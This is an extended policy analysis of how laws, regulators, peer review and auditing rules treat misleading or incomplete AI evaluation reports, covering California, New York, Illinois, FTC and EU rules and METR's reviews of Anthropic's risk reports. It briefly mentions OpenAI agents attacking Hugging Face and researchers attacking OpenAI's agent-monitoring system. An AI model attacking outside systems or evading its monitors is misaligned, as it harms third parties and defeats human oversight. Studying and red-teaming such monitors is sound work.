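New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 expressly covered omissions but punished only developers who knew they were misleading people. The 2026 amendments replaced this with terms that match SB 53's, including the exception for honest and reasonable statements. Under the new terms, developers can be liable for carelessness, but omissions are no longer expressly mentioned. To penalize a misleading omission, New York will have to treat it as a misleading statement.

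The other main statutes weren't written for AI and cover many more businesses:

| Law | Whom it covers | State of mind required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | As in SB 53 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
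| Section 5, Federal Trade Commission Act, United States | Most businesses, but not genuine nonprofits | None | Usually an order; breaking the order costs up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, EU | Businesses dealing with consumers | None | Set by each country; for some cross-border cases the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected |
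| Article 101, AI Act, EU | Developers of general-purpose models that give the European Commission incomplete or misleading information | Intention or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Section 18, Australian Consumer Law | Anyone acting in trade or commerce | None | No fine, but courts can award damages and issue injunctions |
| Section 29, Australian Consumer Law | The same, for listed kinds of claim about goods or services | None | For companies, up to A$50 million, or more if the benefit or turnover was large enough |

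The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. In *International Harvester* (1984), forty years before *Macquarie*, it excluded pure omissions from this definition. The company had known for years that hot fuel could erupt from its tractors' tanks, but didn't effectively warn farmers. The FTC held that this silence wasn't deceptive, but it found the company's conduct unfair. Unfairness is a separate ground under the same statute and requires substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. A developer that stayed silent about a serious danger might face a similar claim.

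The FTC has already applied the deception rule to a claim about AI accuracy. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing. The FTC said the company had trained the model only on academic text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. A developer that advertises a safety score from a narrow test could face a similar allegation.

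The FTC's 1983 policy statement also applies to framing. It warns that accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, because some readers see only the headline. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, with its mismatched ARC-AGI-3 scores and partial footnote, is an example. But Astra was far ahead of the older model even with matching harnesses, so a company defending such a table could argue that the mismatch wouldn't have changed anyone's purchase. The same presentation would be much harder to defend if the two harnesses put the model on different sides of a release threshold.

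On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. An investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and to bring a deception case over an evaluation report, the FTC would still have to identify a statement or omission that was likely to mislead people and mattered to their decisions.

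EU consumer law is stricter about omissions. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, leaving out material information is misleading if an average consumer needs it to make an informed decision and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly also counts as an omission. The hospital group couldn't use these rules because it isn't a consumer, but someone paying for a chatbot subscription could.

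Australian law probably gives a misled business its best chance of a successful claim against an evaluator. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and the claimant doesn't have to prove a duty of care, intent or carelessness. Silence can be misleading if the circumstances create a reasonable expectation that a fact would be disclosed. Academics who publish research for its own sake may not be acting in "trade or commerce", but a paid testing firm would find it hard to argue that it isn't.

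An especially close case under Australia's equivalent rule for financial services is *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). Local councils had lost most of the money they put into complex notes that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had given its top rating. The agency argued that a rating is only an opinion. The Federal Court's appeal bench held that the rating also implied that the agency had reached its opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care, which it hadn't. It had accepted a key figure from the bank that created the notes instead of calculating the figure itself. The reasoning is very similar to that in *Omnicare*, but here it made an outside assessor liable to readers who had never hired it.

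### Professional rules that name omission

Some professional rules deal with omissions more directly than tort law does, and they apply even when nobody has lost money. US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record doesn't accurately represent the research. Publishing one run of ten as if it were the whole experiment fits this description well.

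To find misconduct, an institution must also show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice in the relevant research community, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error doesn't count. An AI researcher might argue that the field has no accepted practice on unpublished runs. That defence seems weak for someone who hid nine contrary results, since scientists in general reject hiding such results, but it is a better defence for someone who left out an early trial with a faulty harness. A researcher found guilty can lose access to federal grants, but the policy covers only federally supported research, so it doesn't apply to most work by developers and private testing firms.

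Engineers have a broader duty. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to include "all relevant and pertinent information" in professional reports. Many state licensing boards have similar rules and can suspend an engineer who breaks them. An engineer could therefore break such a rule by omission alone. If such a rule bound the testing firm's staff, leaving out the ten-attempt results would breach it even if the report drew no conclusion.

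The duty could be unworkable if applied literally to AI, since a single evaluation may produce thousands of pages of logs. A sensible reading would only require reports to include whatever could change a reader's conclusion, which is close to the legal idea of materiality. Few AI evaluators are licensed engineers, so for now the rule is mainly a model for a future code.

### Confidential and hazardous details

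Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to leave out hazardous details or a developer's trade secrets. None of the rules above requires an evaluator to publish everything.

In most cases an evaluator can withhold the details and still disclose that something is missing. SB 53 takes this approach. Developers may redact their required reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An unfavorable result is not a listed reason for redaction. The statute also has no provision that excuses a misleading statement because the redaction behind it was permitted, so a developer that redacts the unfavorable part of a result should probably redact the favorable part too.

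A notice helps only if readers can tell what kind of information is missing. "We have removed some sensitive details" could refer to the recipe for a toxin or to the 13 networks that the model broke into. In a better notice, the evaluator would state that it withheld the attack methods but included every score, and that nothing withheld weakens the conclusion. SecureBio already tells readers whether a removal materially affects its conclusions. Readers still have to trust the evaluator on this, but it is much easier to prove that a specific sentence in the notice is false than to prove that a half-truth is misleading.

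Publishing a score is sometimes hazardous. If an evaluator announces that a released model can reliably help with a particular attack, criminals might use the model for that attack before the developer can fix the problem. The evaluator could reasonably tell the developer and the government first and delay publication. But it shouldn't publish a reassuring summary in the meantime, because readers would act on a conclusion the evaluator knew was wrong.

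A confidentiality contract protects an evaluator less than it might expect. Even if the developer has forbidden the testing firm to publish its ten-attempt results, the hospital group can still complain that the published half misled it, because the group never agreed to the contract. The firm can keep its promise by publishing neither set of results. Before signing, it could also insist on the right to say that it has withdrawn from a report or that the developer has withheld some of the firm's findings.

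## Peer review and outside checking of reports

A reviewer might catch a misleading report early, whereas a reader can sue only after relying on it and suffering a loss. But people use "review" for four different tasks, and in some of them the reviewer has almost no chance of noticing an omission.

| Kind of review | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | When | What follows a bad finding |
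|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference review of a benchmark | Editors or conference organisers | The paper, and often the data and code | Before formal publication, though many authors have already posted the paper online | Rejection or revision, after which the authors can submit it elsewhere |
| Expert review of a developer's risk report | Usually the developer | The report, sometimes with the redacted parts and internal evidence | Often after the developer has released the model | Public criticism, if the reviewer may publish it |
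| Inspection of an evaluator's past work | A regulator or professional body | The working files from a sample of finished jobs | Months or years later | For accountants, compulsory changes, fines or loss of registration; AI evaluators have no inspector |
| Replication | Whoever wants to repeat the test and can afford to | The published method and their own new results | After publication | A correction or a public argument |

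### Conference review and replication

Conference peer review is the only formal check on most academic benchmarks, and reviewers miss many errors, even ones visible in the paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine deliberate major errors each to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors (about 29%) in the first paper, and training made little difference.

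If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of spotting an error, at least one would catch it about 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³). But adding reviewers will not reveal the other nine runs in the ten-run example if the evaluator never mentions them.

Someone who repeats a test is more likely to find what a report left out than someone who only reads the report, because they get new results instead of the author's selection. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The replication therefore showed that readers shouldn't expect 25% from the product, but not that the original score was wrong. AI evaluators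 will often have this problem, since developers change and retire models within months.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of its report.

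METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), is the best example of a reviewer catching a misleading statement. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic's letters that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

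The survey had worse problems than the miscount. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Evaluators make the same mistake when they look for faults after a score of 21% but accept 17% without checking. METR called the follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had at least disclosed the five original answers in its system card.

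METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed, so a headline saying that it agreed with Anthropic would have been true but misleading.

Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR also wrote an updated review without the complaint about the missing answer. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended the original. This was sensible, because readers of the updated version alone might not have learned how much the review had changed.

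The review also had limits. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May, long after customers had begun using the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave so much internal evidence out of its public report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the same veto over it. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusions.

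### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

METR published two more documents on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic publicly described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private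 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

If Brinsa's account is right, the public sentence was defensible as a best guess but hid how close that guess was to the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have noticed this, but METR could because it had both versions.

The second document was a broader study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to say so, and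 it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risk. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

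His reason is plausible, and METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer than Anthropic does. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and METR described much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

### Embedded evaluators since September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing it. OpenAI promised something similar. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then tried to keep significant control over what the evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

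Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and METR can dispute redactions in public without revealing the withheld material. Reuters reports that Anthropic also plans a middle level of access for evaluators who may publish without approval but see less than METR does.

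The day before, METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Private interviews would help most with omissions, because an employee who knows about an unpublished test may not mention it in front of a manager.

According to UA.News, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates AI evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Someone other than management could choose the reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

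It is too early to say how well the new terms work. METR's November study began before the September pledge and was separate from it, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't have the new access either. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. That work was useful but much narrower in scope than a standing right to inspect.

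An earlier METR project shows how contract terms can limit what readers learn. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four AI companies, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. A company could therefore have left because the findings were bad, and readers wouldn't have known. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It disclosed both limits, and there is no evidence that a company left to hide anything, but a silent exit would have much the same effect as an unpublished run.

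### The review duties Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In June, Anthropic published a policy framework proposing that lawmakers require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the relevant part in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a state bill on AI auditing.

Developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review covering:

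- whether the report contains adequate information
- how rigorous its analysis is
- whether the redactions are appropriate, and how much they matter
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially the overall level of risk in each category

Evaluators would have to protect confidential information such as trade secrets and the model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they could generally publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

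In May, METR could say that it hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out, but this framework's duty to comment on redactions would require METR to assess them. The duty to state disagreements with key claims would make it harder for a reviewer to obscure a serious objection with general approval. Neither duty would necessarily have forced Anthropic to reveal what it redacted in November, since the framework also protects confidential intellectual property.

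A reviewer who compares the two versions can find only what the developer wrote down and then removed. If the developer in the running example left the ten-attempt test out of the private version too, the reviewer would have to find it in the logs or ask about it. A good question is "Did you run any other version of this test?", because a developer that wrongly answers "no" has made a false statement, not just an omission. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a method of this kind. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But the checklist relies on the developer's own answers, so it helps less if the developer is willing to lie.

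### Switched outcomes and registered reports

In medicine, outsiders can catch omissions without seeing private files. Researchers running a clinical trial usually register in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and anyone can later compare that list with the published paper.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, 67 in all, against its protocol or registry entry. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. The team judged that 58 of the papers needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

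All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, and all had expert reviewers. The reviewers either didn't compare the papers with the plans or didn't insist on corrections. Editors at one journal objected that registry entries can be incomplete or out of date, so some of the mismatches may have been harmless. But the team accepted changes that the authors had declared, and authors can declare a harmless change in one sentence.

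If medical reviewers miss omissions even when a public plan is available, AI reviewers are unlikely to do better without one. The medical evidence is a weaker guide to how common omissions are in AI reports, because AI evaluations lack the fairly standard list of outcomes that trials have.

Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap probably exists because researchers choose this format for doubtful ideas. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, but the first hypothesis was still supported in only 50% of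 those that didn't.

In another comparison, *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (Soderberg and colleagues, 2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar ordinary papers. On a scale from −4 to +4, they rated the registered reports about one point higher for the rigour of their methods and found no clear difference in novelty. The raters could often tell which format they were reading, which may have influenced their ratings.

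Psychologists are tempted to hide studies that found nothing, while evaluators testing AI systems for dangerous skills are tempted to hide evidence of those skills. Agreeing in advance to publish should help in both cases, but an AI evaluator would need that agreement from the developer rather than a journal.

### Peer review and inspection of audit firms

Until 2002, American audit firms mostly policed each other. A firm would choose another firm to review its quality controls and a sample of its audits. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, one of Andersen's clients, collapsed in an accounting scandal.

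Still, reviewers from the same trade can find real problems, at least in smaller audit firms. In *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) used an insurer's records on such firms and found that weaknesses noted in peer reviews were associated with later malpractice claims.

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose staff inspect the firms that audit public companies. They inspect the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, the inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so these rates don't describe the average audit, and weak evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But investors couldn't tell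 from the published opinions that the auditors had done too little testing to support them.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether inspection changes how auditors behave. Some foreign governments had blocked inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, so he compared auditors it could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. This is encouraging because auditors might otherwise leave out that kind of bad news. The countries that blocked inspections may differ in other ways, although he also looked at changes over time.

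Inspection can fail if the firm knows what the inspectors will look at. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and changed some of the files. The US securities regulator fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. TÜV's announced visits to the breast-implant maker PIP had the same weakness.

If an AI evaluator hid results in 5 of its last 100 reports, an inspector who picks 10 of the 100 at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of those five. Finding the hidden results also depends on the evaluator having kept complete logs and the inspector reading them.

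An AI inspector would also have fewer settled standards to apply and might spend a lot of time arguing about how much elicitation was enough. But checking whether the evaluator ran a test ten times and published one result doesn't require much agreement about methods. Inspection is therefore better suited to catching omissions than to judging whether a new benchmark is good.

### Preregistering an evaluation

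Preregistration would give reviewers and inspectors something to compare a report with. For the model just above a release threshold, the evaluator could do it like this:

1. Write down the question. Does the model succeed at the dangerous task at least 18% of the time, given stated tools and a stated budget?
2. Fix the model version, harness, tasks and scoring, and decide how to treat cheating and broken tasks.
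3. Choose the number of attempts and the rule for a decision. For example, make 400 attempts and clear the model only if it succeeds in 58 or fewer.
4. Decide when a fault justifies a rerun, and apply the same rule to high and low scores.
5. Give the dated plan to someone independent. If the tasks are secret, publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.
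6. Run the test and keep every log.
7. Report the planned result first, then list every change from the plan and every extra run.
8. Have someone else compare the report with the plan.

Under the rule in step 3, a model exactly at the threshold would pass about 4% of the time. The model in the earlier example, with a true success rate of 20%, would pass less than 1% of the time, compared with about 16% if the evaluator did one run and 82% if it could choose among ten runs. The rule's drawback is that a model with a true rate of 15% would fail more than half the time. The developer could reduce that risk by paying for more attempts.

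This works less well if the model changes during the test. Suppose the evaluator makes 200 attempts on one version, which succeeds 10% of the time, and 200 on its replacement, which succeeds 24% of the time. The pooled rate of 17% is under the threshold, but the version the developer will release is well over it. The evaluator should report the two versions separately and start again with a new plan for the second, though a week of access may be too short for that.

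Elicitation also depends on what the evaluator learns during the test. Even after experimenting on spare tasks and settling on a harness for the final test, an evaluator may discover a much better prompt halfway through. The evaluator should use the new prompt and report the results with and without it. A success is still good evidence that the model can do the task even if it was unplanned, but an unplanned failure chosen after several successes is not good evidence that the model can't.

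An evaluator who follows a plan too strictly could report a half-truth. This would have happened if METR had preregistered its standard scoring for GPT-5.6 Sol and left out the other two estimates. The plan should therefore set a minimum for what the evaluator reports.

An evaluator could also register ten plans and publish the results of only one. Medical registries make this visible by listing every trial, including those that never report results, and AI evaluators would need a similar list. Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its threshold for automated AI research, which was updated since the previous report. A new threshold may well be better, but readers need to know whether the developer chose it before or after seeing the results.

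## Accreditation, registration and discipline of evaluators

AI evaluators still need no licence, but California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 on who may audit AI companies and how. Both laws mainly concern audits of whether a company follows the rules, so they don't apply to most evaluation reports.

Governments can control who does this work through registration, accreditation or licensing. Registration puts an auditor's name on an official list. Accreditation means an authority has examined a body and found it competent to carry out particular tests or audits. A licence is permission to do work that would otherwise be illegal. California calls its new system registration. Like a licence, it is compulsory for some audits, but the state doesn't have to check that an auditor is competent before registering it.

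### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text and earlier drafts, and some of the changes between them affect how much the law can do about misleading reports.

A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a firm that checks whether a developer has would be doing a covered audit. The testing firm in the running example would not be doing one, because it tested whether a model could break into networks. Most benchmark papers and capability reports fall outside the law for the same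 reason. Reports by a developer's own staff also fall outside it, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party.

Some cases will be hard to classify. If a developer's framework promises a break-in test before every release, an outsider who runs that test produces evidence of compliance but may not be auditing. Someone who then reviews the test to check whether the developer kept its promise is probably doing an audit.

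An earlier draft covered only audits required by a California statute. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state had enacted no such requirement for AI, so the draft might have regulated nobody at first. The final definition also covers audits that developers commission voluntarily.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides its contact details, its accreditations, the California laws it audits against and a short description of its services. It also submits a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it uses and describes the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

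The draft was stricter. It required a procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the audits met recognised standards, with documents to support the auditor's claims. Under the final text, a firm could cite a NIST publication and briefly explain why it trusts its own methods.

The fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the register. The agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees had to cover the lower figure and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. Many nonprofits couldn't afford that, though a large accounting firm could, so the state may have to pay part of the cost if it wants small evaluators on the register.

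Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system they are auditing, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Without that qualification, an honest auditor of a new kind of system might have been unable to comply. But it also lets an auditor argue that no suitable standard exists, which would be true for many questions about AI. The auditor would still have to use impartial judgement and assign people with the necessary skills.

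The clause on limitations could help misled readers most. An audit report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to the auditor. If the developer refused to hand over its test logs, the auditor would have to disclose this. The duty applies even if leaving out the limitation wouldn't make the rest of the report misleading, so it covers some pure omissions, which investors couldn't sue over under the rule in *Macquarie*.

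But the auditor has to disclose only gaps within the agreed scope, and a developer can avoid scrutiny of its biology tests by leaving them out of the contract. The auditor also gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either to publish it. The developer could quote the good results in a system card without disclosing the limitations.

The report must also state the audit's scope, objectives and results, and include the documents needed to support them. It must state whether the developer followed its internal safety standards and, where appropriate, suggest ways to fix any deficiencies. The auditor must sign and date a statement that it carried out the audit as the law requires.

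An auditor can't take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would have to consider this rule before doing a covered audit of Anthropic. Auditors also can't assess their own work, or assign anyone who, as the developer's employee, had a material role in the audited work during the past 12 months.

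Moving the other way, from auditor to developer, is easier. Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit, but they can the day after it ends. The 2025 drafts would have made auditors wait 12 months, which would have done more to discourage them from writing a lenient report in the hope of a job.

An auditor must keep everything it gave the developer, and any documents needed to show the basis of its results, for ten years. But an auditor that runs a test ten times and reports one score could argue that only the reported run was the basis of its result, and delete the records of the other nine. The agency could prevent this with a regulation requiring auditors to keep the records of every run.

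Anyone can report misconduct on the agency's website, and auditors can't stop their employees from doing so or retaliate against them. The agency may then investigate. If an auditor has broken the law, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but must first give it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest its removal. (Fixing a misleading report doesn't help a reader who has already acted on it.)

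The law sets no fines for auditors, requires no inspections and gives misled readers no new right to sue. An auditor removed from the register could still sell capability tests like the one in the running example, since those don't require registration.

### The dropped ban on misrepresentation

The July 2025 version of the bill would have banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law contains no such ban.

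This matters less than it might seem, because an auditor that lies about its results would still break the duty to report impartially, and one that hides a material gap would break the duty to describe limitations. The agency can act on either breach without proving that the auditor knew the report was misleading, which the old ban would have required. Fraud law also still applies. But a rule that expressly bans misrepresentation would be easier to apply than one that requires "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment", especially if an auditor discloses every gap and then describes the results too favourably.

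### The separate route for accountants

Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. These include California's accountancy law and the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Attestation means examining and reporting on someone else's claim.

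Accountants' reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires. Attestation standards deal with missing evidence much as ISAE 3000 does, so the difference in wording probably matters little if the accountant does the work properly.

Discipline differs more between accountants and other auditors. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The board can suspend or revoke a licence, so an accountant could lose the right to do any public accounting because of one bad AI audit. Other auditors risk losing only their place on the register. But the board knows far more about accounting than about AI, and would probably need outside help to judge whether an audit of a model's safety controls was competent.

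The board warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping regulators and inconsistent audits. The separate route deals with some of the overlap, but it also means two auditors who make the same mistake could face different investigators and very different penalties.

### Independent verification organisations under SB 813

SB 813, a second California law signed at the same time, creates the voluntary status of independent verification organisation for auditors with expertise in AI risk. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, says the law takes effect on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating these organisations and its procedures for suspending them.

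The July 2026 draft would have done much more by creating a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two tiers of standards. A *minimum compliance standard* would have covered what state law requires, and an *advanced safety standard* would have identified systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The Assembly committee suggested adding staff or using working groups.

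Legislators dropped the commission and the two tiers. Under the final law, the agency has to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This partly addresses the Chamber's objection but leaves California without a body whose job is to write standards for AI audits.

SB 813 is closer to the work of AI evaluators than AB 1405 is. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and the agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. Developers can pay these organisations at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the results. The law also states that an organisation doesn't have to carry out legal compliance audits to register. This seems to conflict with the law's definitions, under which every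 such organisation is an auditor that does covered audits, so the agency may have to clarify whether a group that only tests models can apply.

The agency's suspension procedures must include ways to consider "material misrepresentations" in audit reports, along with conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The word "knowingly" doesn't appear, so the agency could write procedures that cover careless misrepresentations as well as lies. If it also treats half-truths as misrepresentations, California will be able to discipline evaluators for what they leave out, but only those that had applied for the status, and no developer has to use them.

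### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Neither California law requires audits, but Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them for developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of these models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

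According to the Assembly committee's summary of the bill, an audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, the state of the developer's internal controls, the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The description of that information would help a reader notice if the auditor had never seen the test logs. The lead auditor signs the report.

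Readers will see more of the audit reports under Illinois SB 315 than of those under AB 1405. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois doesn't appear to have created a register from which it could remove a bad auditor.

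The audits have a more basic limitation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If a developer's framework promises one attempt on each of 20 simulated networks, and the developer does that, the auditor can accurately report that it complied, even though the model might break into networks on 10% of attempts. An auditor could mention that the test was weak when recommending improvements, but a reader who sees only "substantially complied" would not know that.

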